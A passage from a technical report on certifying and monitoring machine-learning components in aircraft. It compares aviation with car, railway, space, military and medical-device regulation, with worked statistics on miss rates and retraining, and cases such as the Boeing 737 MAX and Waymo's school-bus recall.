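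The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, criticised the delegation of approval work to Boeing employees. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. Both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the aircraft complied with the rules, which the committee took as evidence that the oversight system was flawed.

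A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to review the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature of an airliner before it delegates findings on that feature. Perfect traceability and thorough tests would not have corrected the assumption that pilots would respond to MCAS in time. A company with a learned component should expect similar questions about its assumptions, particularly if it expands the model's role late in the project.

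### Criticism of both approaches

Compliance with a process does not measure safety. Graydon and Holloway write in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, or even what "work" would mean. Aviation software has a good record, but that may be largely due to experienced engineers, redundant designs and cautious operation, and nobody has tested this by building a comparable fleet without the standards.

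Defenders of prescribed objectives can reply that decades of safe service are still evidence, even if nobody can tell exactly what caused the safety. A list of objectives also treats applicants equally and makes it harder to skip tedious work under pressure. This is a good defence of DO-178C for conventional software, but a weaker one for the new machine-learning objectives, which have no service record.

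Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. A well-known example is the safety case for the British military's Nimrod aircraft, one of which was lost in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that those who prepared the safety case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for so many years. They had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

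Supporters of safety cases answer that a good one records doubts as well as evidence, and that independent reviewers should try to refute it. They can add that a list does not prevent bias either, since Boeing made its assumption about pilots within a prescribed process. An explicit argument would have stated that assumption, so reviewers could have challenged it. But if Boeing had written the argument, it might have cited the same incomplete simulator tests.

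The two approaches work better together. A list helps ensure that nobody forgets to separate the test data or record the final weights, while an argument is better for judging whether the results show that the system is safe. Neither is much protection if the team can decide afterwards what counts as good enough. ADIMA's requirement for judging the health of an LED set limits of 5% for false positives and 1% for false negatives. In tests, the system classed 14% of new LEDs as aged and 16.5% of aged ones as new. The team accepted both figures, partly because an aged LED still lights up. That may be reasonable, but an independent reviewer should ask whether the team would have accepted those figures before it saw the results.

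## Monitoring the system in service and changing the model

An authority approves a design partly on assumptions about equipment failures, crew behaviour and operating conditions. Continuing airworthiness work compares those assumptions with what happens in service, and the authority can restrict or ground the aircraft if the assumptions are wrong. For a learned component, this work must also catch errors that occur without any broken part.

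### From an occurrence to a compulsory correction

Crews, mechanics and operators must report occurrences that endangered an aircraft or could have done so. EASA lists what follows under Part 21, the EU's rules on approving designs and changes to them:

1. The approval holder collects, investigates and analyses the reports.
2. It informs the authority of any condition that may be unsafe and investigates the cause.
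3. The authority determines whether the condition is unsafe.
4. If it is, the authority settles what operators must do and by when.
5. The authority issues an airworthiness directive, which makes the action compulsory.

The third step takes judgement, and EASA has separate guidance on it, which it proposed to revise in *NPA 2025-02(C)* (2025).

The manufacturer usually describes the correction in a service bulletin, which an operator may be free to ignore until a directive makes it compulsory. For example, a proposed American directive (Federal Register, 2025) would require mechanics to replace the left and right units of an avionics system and repeat an installation test until the system passes. Airlines and manufacturers also run safety management systems, in which they study flight recordings, near misses and audits to find hazards before they cause accidents.

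This process also works for a learned component, but the correction is different. Suppose several crews report that a traffic detector misses white gliders against cloud. Every aircraft using the same model has the same weakness, so replacing one aircraft's computer would not help. Retraining the model and approving the new version could take months. In the meantime, a directive could require crews to switch the display off in cloudy conditions, or to check the cloudy parts of the sky by eye.

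### Errors that nobody reports

A pilot cannot report a glider that neither the pilot nor the detector saw. If crews notice and report one miss in ten, the chance that eight misses produce no report is 0.9⁸, or 43%. According to EASA, proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper extends its guidance to operations in which the user may be remote or absent. Those operations would have even fewer people in a position to notice a miss.

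EASA asks for a continuous safety assessment. Before the system enters service, the applicant decides what data to record and sets the metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods. The data must show whether performance is declining and whether the assumptions about the operational design domain (ODD) still hold. EASA suggests that the applicant then use the data to update the original safety assessment and check that the system still meets its safety objectives. For aircraft, it says these checks could be certification maintenance requirements, which are periodic tasks that the safety assessment makes compulsory.

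In a 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA advises them to ask about monitoring before discussing a detailed route to approval. This is good advice, because an applicant cannot easily add recording equipment to a finished design. There is little public record of the method in service. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, expected a traffic detector to receive a certificate possibly in early 2026, with continuous safety assessment to follow. No such certificate had become public by early December.

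Recording everything is rarely practical. A camera that takes ten colour images a second, each 1,024 pixels square, produces about 113 gigabytes per flight hour before compression. The aircraft can instead keep a short summary of every image and save the full images only when something suggests an error. One sign is that another aircraft first appears on the display at close range, when the detector should have found it earlier. A second is that the radio receiver picks up a nearby aircraft that the detector misses.

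Comparison with the receiver also gives the number of encounters, which engineers need to calculate a miss rate. But it covers only aircraft that transmit, and these may be larger or easier to see than the gliders that don't. The aircraft carrying the system should therefore also save some images at random for people to label. These will contain few misses, but they can reveal kinds of error that the engineers didn't anticipate when they chose what triggers a recording.

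### Drift in the sensors and the surroundings

Drift is a change after approval that makes the model's inputs, or the correct outputs for them, differ from those in development. For example, a camera lens may slowly become hazy, or new kinds of drone may appear in the airspace. Onboard monitors can flag some unfamiliar images during a flight, but engineers can see slow changes more clearly by comparing many flights. If one aircraft's images lose contrast but those from other aircraft on the same routes don't, its camera is probably at fault. If images from the whole fleet change together, the cause is more likely to be the season, the routes or a software update.

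The miss rate can rise even if nothing in the aircraft has changed. Suppose a detector misses 0.55% of encounters at dusk and 0.05% in daylight. With 10% of encounters at dusk, its average miss rate is:

0.10 × 0.55% + 0.90 × 0.05% = 0.10%

If the airline adds evening flights and the share of encounters at dusk rises to 30%, the miss rate becomes 0.20%. Engineers who record the time of day will notice the change quickly, because about 90 of every 300 encounters will be at dusk instead of 30. The change would take far longer to show up in the miss count, since 300 encounters produce on average only 0.6 misses instead of 0.3. But monitoring the inputs works only for conditions that somebody thought to measure, and many changes in the inputs are harmless.

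### Eight misses in 3,000 encounters

Suppose the authority accepted a detector at one miss per 1,000 encounters, and the fleet then records eight misses in 3,000. The expected number was three. If the rate has not changed and misses are independent, the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, gives the probability of eight or more:

P(8 or more) = 1 − Σ e⁻³ · 3ᵏ / *k*!, summed from *k* = 0 to 7, ≈ 0.012

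A detector that still missed at the accepted rate would produce a result this bad about 1.2% of the time. The chance that the detector has become worse also depends on how likely that was beforehand, so it is not simply 98.8%. Eight misses are about 12.7 times as likely at double the accepted rate as at the accepted rate. If engineers expected beforehand that one detector in twenty would miss at double the accepted rate in service, the eight misses raise the chance that this is one of them from 5% to about 40%.

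The count justifies an investigation, and the first task is to look at the eight misses. If five of them involved the same glider over the same airfield on one afternoon, they are closer to one event than five, which brings the total to about four. Four or more events would occur by chance 35% of the time. If most of the misses occurred at dusk on different days, the applicant has found a likely cause and could restrict use at dusk before the statistics become conclusive. How long the authority can wait depends mainly on how much harm a miss could do. Restricting an advisory display has little downside when the crew is alert, and the case for a restriction is much stronger if the aircraft steers itself.

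Repeated checks create another difficulty, because each one adds a chance of a false alarm. The table compares three thresholds for a fleet that checks its count after every 3,000 encounters.

| Misses that trigger an alarm | Chance of a false alarm in one check | Chance of at least one in 60 checks | Average number of checks to detect a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 8.4% | 99.5% | 1.8 |
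| 8 or more | 1.2% | 51% | 3.9 |
| 10 or more | 0.1% | 6% | 12 |

Examining many airports or aircraft types separately also raises the chance of a false alarm. With a threshold of eight misses, checking twenty groups of 3,000 encounters each gives a 21% chance of at least one false alarm. A sensible plan might be to start an inexpensive review at six misses and a formal investigation at eight, and to require action only if there is stronger evidence or a confirmed cause.

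Engineers can also keep a running score that allows for repeated checks:

score = 2^(number of misses) · e^(−encounters ÷ 1,000)

The score compares how well a doubled rate and the accepted rate explain the whole record. If the rate has not risen, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often engineers check it. Eight misses in 3,000 encounters give a score of 12.7, which is too low for an alarm. Six more in the next 3,000 would raise it to about 41. A long period of good service makes the score very small, so a later deterioration takes a long time to detect. Engineers can restart the score at intervals, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

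Statistical monitoring requires a large fleet. With one encounter per 100 flight hours, as in the earlier example, 3,000 encounters take 300,000 hours. A thousand airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would reach that total in about five weeks. Fifty light aircraft that each fly 500 hours a year would take twelve years. The approval holder for a small fleet therefore has to investigate every miss it can find rather than wait for a statistical alarm.

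### What a few changed weights can do

Investigators may conclude that the model needs retraining. In the landing-gear warning described earlier, changing the limit from 500 to 600 feet affects the outcome only at altitudes from 500 feet up to 600. Retraining a neural network changes its weights, and the effects are not confined to a range like this because each weight contributes to the result for every input that activates its node.

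Suppose a detector reports an aircraft when its final score is above zero, and retraining raises one weight from 0.4 to 0.5.

| Image | Node's output | Sum of all other terms | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White glider against cloud | 2 | −0.9 | −0.1 (missed) | +0.1 (found) |
| Sunlit roof | 3 | −1.4 | −0.2 (correctly ignored) | +0.1 (false alarm) |

The change corrects the error but creates another in a scene with no gliders or clouds. Retraining also usually changes most of the weights. A team can change fewer weights by freezing the early layers and retraining only the last one, but the last layer still affects every output.

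### Approving a retrained model

The approval holder begins with an impact analysis, a review of everything the change could affect. For the traffic detector, this includes the network, the tracking software, which the team may have tuned to the old model's pattern of errors, and the crews, who may have learned to distrust the display near clouds. If the new images contain conditions that the ODD excluded, the team also has to revise the ODD and the requirements.

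The next step is to classify the change. Under Part 21, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics that affect airworthiness, and every other change is major. The authority approves major changes, while a company with a suitable design organisation approval can approve minor ones itself. For conventional software, EASA's guidance generally treats a change to level A or B code as major unless it only varies a parameter within a range that the applicant has already verified. A change to level C code is normally major only if it alters the code deeply.

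A retrained model should count as a major change unless the applicant and the authority have agreed on narrower criteria. Retraining meant to change what the detector finds clearly affects its operation. An applicant might argue that weights are parameters and that the new values lie within the old range, but this argument is weak because testing one set of weights verifies only that set, not other combinations in the range.

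Regression testing then checks that the new model still does what the old one did. Suppose the team runs both on 10,000 recorded encounters. The old model missed ten and the new one misses six, which looks like an improvement of 40%. A comparison of individual encounters gives a less reassuring picture:

- The new model finds nine aircraft that the old one missed.
- It misses five that the old one found.
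- Both models miss one.

If the two models were equally good, a split at least this favourable among the fourteen changed results would still occur 21% of the time, so the overall improvement may be chance. The new model did, however, miss five cases that the old one found. If three of those are helicopters over water, which the old model always found, the team has to decide whether the improvement elsewhere justifies missing them.

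The team can use the old recordings for this comparison, but not to support a new claim about reliability if it used them to guide the retraining. Showing again that the miss rate is below one in 1,000 takes 2,995 new encounters without a miss. Monthly updates would need about 36,000 new encounters a year, but the fleet of a thousand airliners would record about 30,000. The number of updates a company can justify therefore depends on its supply of new test data as well as on how quickly the authority works.

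After the tests, the team repeats the checks on the flight computer and revises the safety case, the manuals and, if necessary, the crew training. The new weights get their own part number, and operators install them by following a service bulletin. Each recording should also identify the model version in use. Otherwise, results from aircraft that still carry the old model may hide a decline in the new model's performance.

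### Why models do not learn in flight

A model that learned during operation would avoid these delays, but every aircraft would soon have a different design that nobody had tested. The aircraft also has no reliable source of correct answers to learn from. If the detector misses a glider and then trains on the empty display as if it were correct, it may learn to miss similar gliders more consistently. Investigators would struggle to reproduce an error if the weights had changed since the accident. EASA warns of poisoning, in which an attacker alters data to change a model's behaviour, and learning in service would give an attacker more opportunities to do this.

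EASA and the FAA both start with models that stay fixed in service. EASA told Halldale that its proposed rules would require developers to train updates offline and introduce them through a controlled and documented process, while monitoring continues in service.

A frozen model can also become less accurate as conditions change. *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* describes a study by Subasri and colleagues of the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, in which changes in patients, admission sources and laboratory tests made a model's predictions significantly worse. During the COVID-19 pandemic, retraining in response to drift raised the model's score by 0.44 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The score without retraining can therefore have been at most 0.56. Air traffic rarely changes as abruptly as hospital admissions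 did in 2020, but a model that nobody updates can still become unsafe.

### Plans for change approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets a manufacturer get some future changes approved along with the original product. Congress gave this method a specific legal basis in December 2022. The FDA explains it in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the August 2025 edition of the guidance keeps the same three parts of the plan.

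| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer must describe | Possible entry for a scan reader |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it intends to make | Retrain on scans from two more scanner models |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with limits set in advance | Find at least 90% of tumours in scans from new hospitals |
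| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will control the risks | Check that accuracy does not fall for any age group |

The manufacturer can then make these changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. A manufacturer whose retrained model fails its test, or that wants to make a change outside the plan, will probably need to apply again. If the manufacturer doesn't follow the plan, the FDA generally considers the device illegal to sell. The plan may cover automatically installed updates, which goes further than aviation authorities accept. Users should learn from the labelling that the device has such a plan and that updates may change how it performs.

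One company used a plan to update Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same limits for detecting the disease and avoiding false alarms as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and performance could not fall in any subgroup. Keeping the original limits matters because, if each version only had to come within one percentage point of the last, ten updates could lower accuracy by ten points without failing a test.

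Few manufacturers have used these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Dabek and colleagues found them for only 43 of 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. They called this a possible missed opportunity and could not identify what was holding manufacturers back. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). Inconsistent FDA records may explain part of the difference. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reviewed 34 radiology devices with plans and found that the FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices disagreed for nine.

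More seriously, that review also found that none of the public summaries described continuous monitoring of performance or stated how much drift would trigger retraining. Without monitoring, a decline in performance may go unnoticed, which limits the value of a plan for replacing the model. The full plans may contain more than the summaries, since manufacturers can withhold trade secrets, but doctors and outside researchers cannot check. *AEGIS* adds that a gradual decline in performance does not count as a reportable event, so the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture it. Paulsen, at the FDA, has presented slides quoting an article in which FDA officials say that AI performance should be monitored where the device is used.

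Aviation could adopt the idea in a narrow form. The applicant and the authority could agree at the first approval that retraining on more images from the existing ODD counts as a minor change if the architecture and limits stay the same and the new model passes fresh tests. A change that extended the ODD or gave the model a new role would remain major. The main objection is that an update may reach hundreds of aircraft within days, so one mistake in the protocol would affect all of them. Installing the new model on a few aircraft first, with its output recorded but hidden from the crew, would reduce this risk.

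### Bringing operational data back into development

Software companies often use DevOps, a continuous cycle of development and operation in which they release small updates frequently, based on information from users. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) proposes adding such a cycle to the W-shaped process. Based on monitoring in service, engineers would re-examine the ML constituent and, if necessary, its data, requirements and architecture. The aircraft's high-level requirements would stay fixed so that separately developed systems remained compatible, but the ML constituent's detailed requirements could change with each cycle.

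The paper also discusses SafeOps, a version of this cycle for autonomous systems. It consists of diagnosis, measurement and modification, and is meant to keep the system within its safety standards during operation. Both proposals address changes after certification, which EASA and Daedalean's joint reports had left for later study.

These proposals and the FDA's plans solve different problems. The cycle sets out how to use a miss in service to improve the model, but each new model still needs change approval, so an airline would receive updates far less often than a smartphone user does. The FDA's method shortens the approval but relies on the manufacturer to notice when a change is needed. Hardware limits both, because a larger network may not fit on a flight computer that the operator cannot easily replace. For aviation, monitoring seems the more urgent half of the cycle, since it is useful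 even if the authority treats every retrained model as a major change.

Monitoring also depends on the pilots who produce the data. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that companies should use pilots' operational data only with the pilots' collective consent, never to punish them, and only within the scope of the system as originally certified. The last condition could prevent a manufacturer from using recordings to train a model with a wider role. Pilots have reason to be cautious, because a recording that shows the detector missing a glider may also show that the pilot was not looking outside. If pilots expect punishment, they will report fewer of the misses that the recorder did not catch, so the manufacturer and the airline need to agree on how the data may be used before the system enters service.

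## How other sectors handle the same tasks

Carmakers, railways, space agencies, air forces and makers of medical devices also work with trained models whose errors could kill people, and they face much the same technical problems. Delseny and colleagues, a working group from the aircraft, railway and car industries, agreed on one list of seven challenges, including how to specify what a model must do and how to verify that it does it. The sectors differ far more in who judges the evidence, what target it must meet and what happens if the judgement proves wrong.

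| Sector | Who decides, and when | Target | Main evidence | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aircraft | Aviation authority, before service | About 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition | Compliance with agreed objectives, tests of the product | Authority approves major changes |
| Cars under UN type approval | National approval authority, before sale | No unreasonable risk, and at least the level of a competent and careful driver | Audited safety management, safety case, tests | Authority extends the approval if an update affects it |
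| Cars in the United States | Manufacturer, before sale; regulator can act afterwards | Federal standards, and no defect that creates an unreasonable risk | Manufacturer's own tests | Manufacturer updates freely and recalls defective versions |
| Railways in the EU | EU agency or national safety authority, before service | An accepted code, a comparable system, or up to 10⁻⁹ per operating hour | Safety case that an independent assessor has checked | New assessment if the change is significant |
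| European spacecraft | Customer, at reviews before launch | Set in the contract | Reviews and tests under ECSS standards | Customer agrees to new software |
| Military aircraft | The state's own military authority, before service | Set by the state, which can weigh risk against the mission | Civil evidence where it fits, plus military criteria | Military authority approves them |
| Medical devices in the United States | FDA, before sale for most AI devices | Safe and effective, often through equivalence to an existing device | Performance tests, with clinical trials for the riskiest devices | New application, unless a change plan approved in advance covers it |
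| Medical devices in the EU | Notified body, before sale for all but the lowest risks | Benefits outweigh risks | Technical file, clinical evaluation, audit of the company | Notified body approves significant changes |
| Industrial equipment | Manufacturer, often with an independent assessor | One of four safety integrity levels | Work under IEC 61508 | Impact analysis, then repetition of the affected work |

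### Standards for cars

Carmakers sort hazards by cause. Suppose a car with automatic braking fails to stop for a pedestrian at night. If a short circuit blocked the brake command, ISO 26262 applies, because it covers malfunctions in vehicle electronics. If every part worked but the camera could not distinguish dark clothing from the road, ISO 21448 (2022) applies, because it covers hazards that occur without a malfunction. If the neural network missed the pedestrian because its training images contained few people in dark clothes, ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI, also applies.

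ISO 26262 grades a hazard by severity (1 to 3), exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters, 1 to 4) and controllability (how hard it is for people to avoid the harm, 1 to 3). Adding the three figures gives the same result as the standard. A total of 10 gives D, the strictest automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), while 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower requires only ordinary quality management. Unwanted full braking on a motorway might score 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. If it could happen only in a very rare situation, the total would be 3 + 1 + 3 = 7.

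The assurance level of an aircraft function starts from how severe a failure would be, so engineers cannot lower it by three grades merely because the dangerous situation is rare. Carmakers are used to a reduction when a driver can bring the vehicle back under control, but driverless cars do not qualify for it because they have no driver.

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current. Its replacement was a working draft in March 2026, according to a national listing of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2026). In *What to Expect With Version 3 of ISO 26262*, UL Solutions expects the new edition to adapt the software requirements to machine learning and add guidance on training data.

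Under ISO 21448, developers classify driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They change the design to reduce the risk in known hazardous situations, and use varied road tests and simulations to look for unknown ones. Discovering a new hazard on a test drive is therefore a useful result. Pai's fault tree for the sign detector applies the same idea to aircraft.

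ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. It focuses on machine learning but leaves out the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks. ISO already plans to revise it. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), a proposal registered in March, would set general requirements for any kind of AI and leave machine learning to later parts. In June, work began on a report about DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026). Carmakers thus have a published document on AI, while aviation's ED-324 is still unpublished, but neither sector has settled requirements.

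UL 4600, first issued in 2020, covers the safety case for an entire automated vehicle, including its maintenance and the people who support it remotely. It lists the topics that the safety case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no performance target and prescribes no particular tests.

### Type approval and self-certification

In Europe, a manufacturer submits a type of car to a national authority, which arranges tests and audits and then approves the type. Other EU countries accept that approval. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet the federal standards and sells them without prior approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can then test vehicles, investigate defects and order recalls.

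American self-certification works best for properties that a standard can define, such as stopping distance. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for hand or foot brake controls in cars that no person will drive. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, explains that these cars would still have to stop within the same distance, but that the standard does not cover whether a car brakes at the right moment. A car whose network detects pedestrians too late could therefore comply with the standard.

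NHTSA instead relies on its general power over defects and on incident reports that it orders companies to submit. It withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for automated vehicles in June 2026, after industry comments suggested that few companies would join and safety groups objected that a voluntary scheme was too weak. Some states add their own controls. California, for instance, requires a permit for driverless cars and can suspend it.

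### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for cars that drive themselves without human supervision. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* describes two votes on identical requirements. One added them to a 1958 agreement, under which countries accept each other's approvals. The other added them to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada but does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals. The American vote does not make the rules law in the United States, where NHTSA would first have to complete its own rulemaking.

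Reports differ on when the new global rules for driverless vehicles take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put the date about one month away, but the secretary of the working party that drafted the rules told the news agency AFP to expect January 2027. The later date fits the six months that the 1958 agreement gives countries to object.

Under the UN rules for automated driving systems, the manufacturer must operate an audited safety management system, submit a safety case, test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitor it after sale. The vehicle must record safety data. According to UN session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on these measures than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. This makes sense for driving, since no list of tests could cover every street, but it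 gives each authority more discretion.

Under mutual recognition, an approval authority's judgement of a car also matters in other countries. Switzerland asked whether the rules on authorities' competence would also apply to countries that receive an approved car, and the United Kingdom replied that they apply only to the country that grants the approval. Every other country therefore depends on the expertise of the authority the manufacturer chose. For aircraft, EASA and the FAA may recognise much of each other's work, but each still validates a novel foreign design, as they planned to do for PilotEye.

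The safety target for automated driving systems is also open to interpretation. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems* describes it as freedom from unreasonable risk and performance at least as good as that of "a competent and careful human driver". In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the United Kingdom proposed that each manufacturer explain how it applies this phrase, and listed two approaches.

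One approach compares the driving system with a model of a good driver. Suppose that driver reacts in 1.2 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 17 metres before braking and 14 metres while braking, so the system should avoid hitting anyone who steps out more than about 31 metres ahead. The other approach examines behaviour, such as whether the car slows down near a crossing before anyone steps out. A system can pass the first check and fail the second, so an authority has good reason to ask for both.

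### Waymo and the school buses

A series of incidents in Texas shows how much a system's safety depends on work outside its design. On 20 August 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo gave this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The feature had not caused this behaviour before the update, and the company's checks before release did not prevent it.

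Monitoring in service found the fault. Waymo traced the first known event to 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing buses. On 30 October the company decided to release a correction outside its normal schedule, and all 3,067 cars had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first event. No collision resulted, though the cars received 12 citations. The Austin school district, which documented 19 incidents, asked Waymo not to operate at the times when children usually board and leave buses. NHTSA asked the company whether it would comply.

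A different problem appeared after the correction. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, does not yet give a probable cause. But the car had already stopped, and its next action depended on how Waymo trained its remote assistants, what they could see, and whether one person's answer was enough to send the car past a bus.

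Five other vehicles passed the same bus. In deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board had looked at how often human drivers do this. Such comparisons are useful, but the UN target refers to a careful driver, who would have waited.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query does not establish that the recall failed, and the later incidents may have several causes. They still show why a company should keep counting the dangerous outcome after a correction, because tests can confirm that the known cause is gone while other causes keep producing the same outcome.

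### Railways and industrial equipment

European railways use a family of standards that begins with EN 50126 (2017), which covers reliability, availability, maintainability and safety throughout a system's life. EN 50129 (2018) sets out the safety case for signalling. For software, EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023. The 2011 edition of EN 50128 mentioned AI only as a way to correct faults during operation, and advised against it for safety functions. Unlike EASA's concept paper, the family has no detailed objectives for training data and models.

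Under EU law, a railway company can justify a risk by following an accepted code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. A new learned component usually has no code to follow and no close predecessor, so the company must estimate the risk explicitly. If a failure could directly kill many people, the failure rate must not exceed 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. Like an aircraft maker, a railway company that uses a neural network in such a role cannot test it for long enough to show that it meets this limit.

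The difficulty of certifying machine learning is easier to avoid on railways. Conventional signalling can keep trains apart and limit their speed, while a neural network detects people and objects on the track in camera images, a task the driver does by eye now. An error by the network then cannot cause two trains to collide. The train can also stop, though not quickly. At 160 km/h, braking at 0.7 m/s², it needs about 1.4 km, so the network has to recognise a person at a distance where that person covers very few pixels.

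IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, is the model for much of ISO 26262 and the railway standards. Its second edition (2010) defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function in continuous use, SIL 4 allows between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. The standard recommends techniques for each level and advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. Manufacturers may assess some equipment themselves, but other equipment needs an outside assessor. For example, the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires a notified body to assess safety components whose behaviour develops through machine learning.

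ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) explains how engineers might bring AI into this system. It first classifies the technology by whether existing safety methods can assure it. Those methods are enough for Class I, Class II needs additional measures, and Class III has no known way to reach adequate assurance. A small network that copies a fully known table might be in Class I, while one that finds pedestrians in camera images would be in Class II at best. The report also classifies what the AI does, from making decisions inside a safety function to having no influence on safety. As a technical report, it contains no requirements, but a follow-up project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

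### Spacecraft and military aircraft

A satellite's customer, such as the European Space Agency, decides at a series of reviews whether the satellite is ready for launch. Standards from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) become binding when the customer writes them into the contract. The ECSS published a machine learning handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, in November 2024. The handbook is guidance, so a supplier has to follow only the parts that the customer turns into requirements.

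Radiation can flip a bit in a satellite's memory, a problem that designers of most ground equipment can ignore. The effect on a neural network depends on which bit flips. In a weight of 0.0317 stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the last bit barely changes the value, but flipping the first bit of the exponent changes it to about 10³⁷. Error-correcting memory and regular checks of the stored weights protect against this. They are also useful in aircraft, which receive more radiation at cruising altitude than computers do on the ground.

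If something goes wrong, many spacecraft can enter a safe mode, in which they point their solar panels at the Sun and wait for instructions. That is a good fallback for a satellite taking pictures, but not for a spacecraft about to land. *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (2026), by Neophytides and Boeing's Vidal Franco, recommends deterministic fallbacks, tests for changes in the data and a gradual introduction. The guidelines draw on EASA and FAA documents, so they carry aviation practice over to space.

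Military authorities certify their own state's aircraft and can accept risks that a civil authority would refuse. *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (Capdevila Llompart, 2023), a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, found that military work on rules for machine learning lagged behind civil work. The thesis proposes a NATO standardisation agreement and examines a camera system that guides air-to-air refuelling. Civil guidance covers much of what such a system needs, but it was not written for evasive manoeuvres, target identification or weapons.

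The mission changes the calculation. Suppose a network can make a jet swerve automatically to avoid a missile, and an unnecessary or badly timed swerve destroys the jet once in 100,000 flights. In a war, missiles attack one flight in 1,000, and the network lowers the chance of losing the jet in an attack from 20% to 5%:

losses prevented per flight = 0.001 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴

That is fifteen times the 10⁻⁵ risk that the network adds. On a training flight nobody fires a missile, so the network only adds risk, and the authority might require crews to switch it off. In the United States, the military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, requires a more senior official to accept the risk when it is higher, which at least identifies who decided that the mission was worth the risk.

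### Medical devices

The FDA authorises most AI medical devices by comparing each one with a device already on the market. If the new device has the same intended use and is as safe and effective, the manufacturer often needs no large clinical trial. This comparison provides little assurance if the older device was never tested thoroughly. The riskiest devices need a full application with clinical evidence.

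In the EU, manufacturers take most diagnostic software to a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. The notified body examines the technical file, the clinical evaluation and the company's quality system. Manufacturers choose the notified body and pay its fees, which is partly why national authorities supervise these bodies. An aircraft maker in Europe also pays fees to EASA, but it cannot choose a different assessor.

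Results are easier to check in medicine than in aviation. If a program finds no tumour in a scan, a later scan or biopsy may reveal one, and the hospital can compare that result with the program's. When a traffic detector misses a glider that passes safely, no later test reveals the miss. A doctor can also usually read the scan without the program, if the doctor has kept the skill and has time.

### What transfers to aircraft

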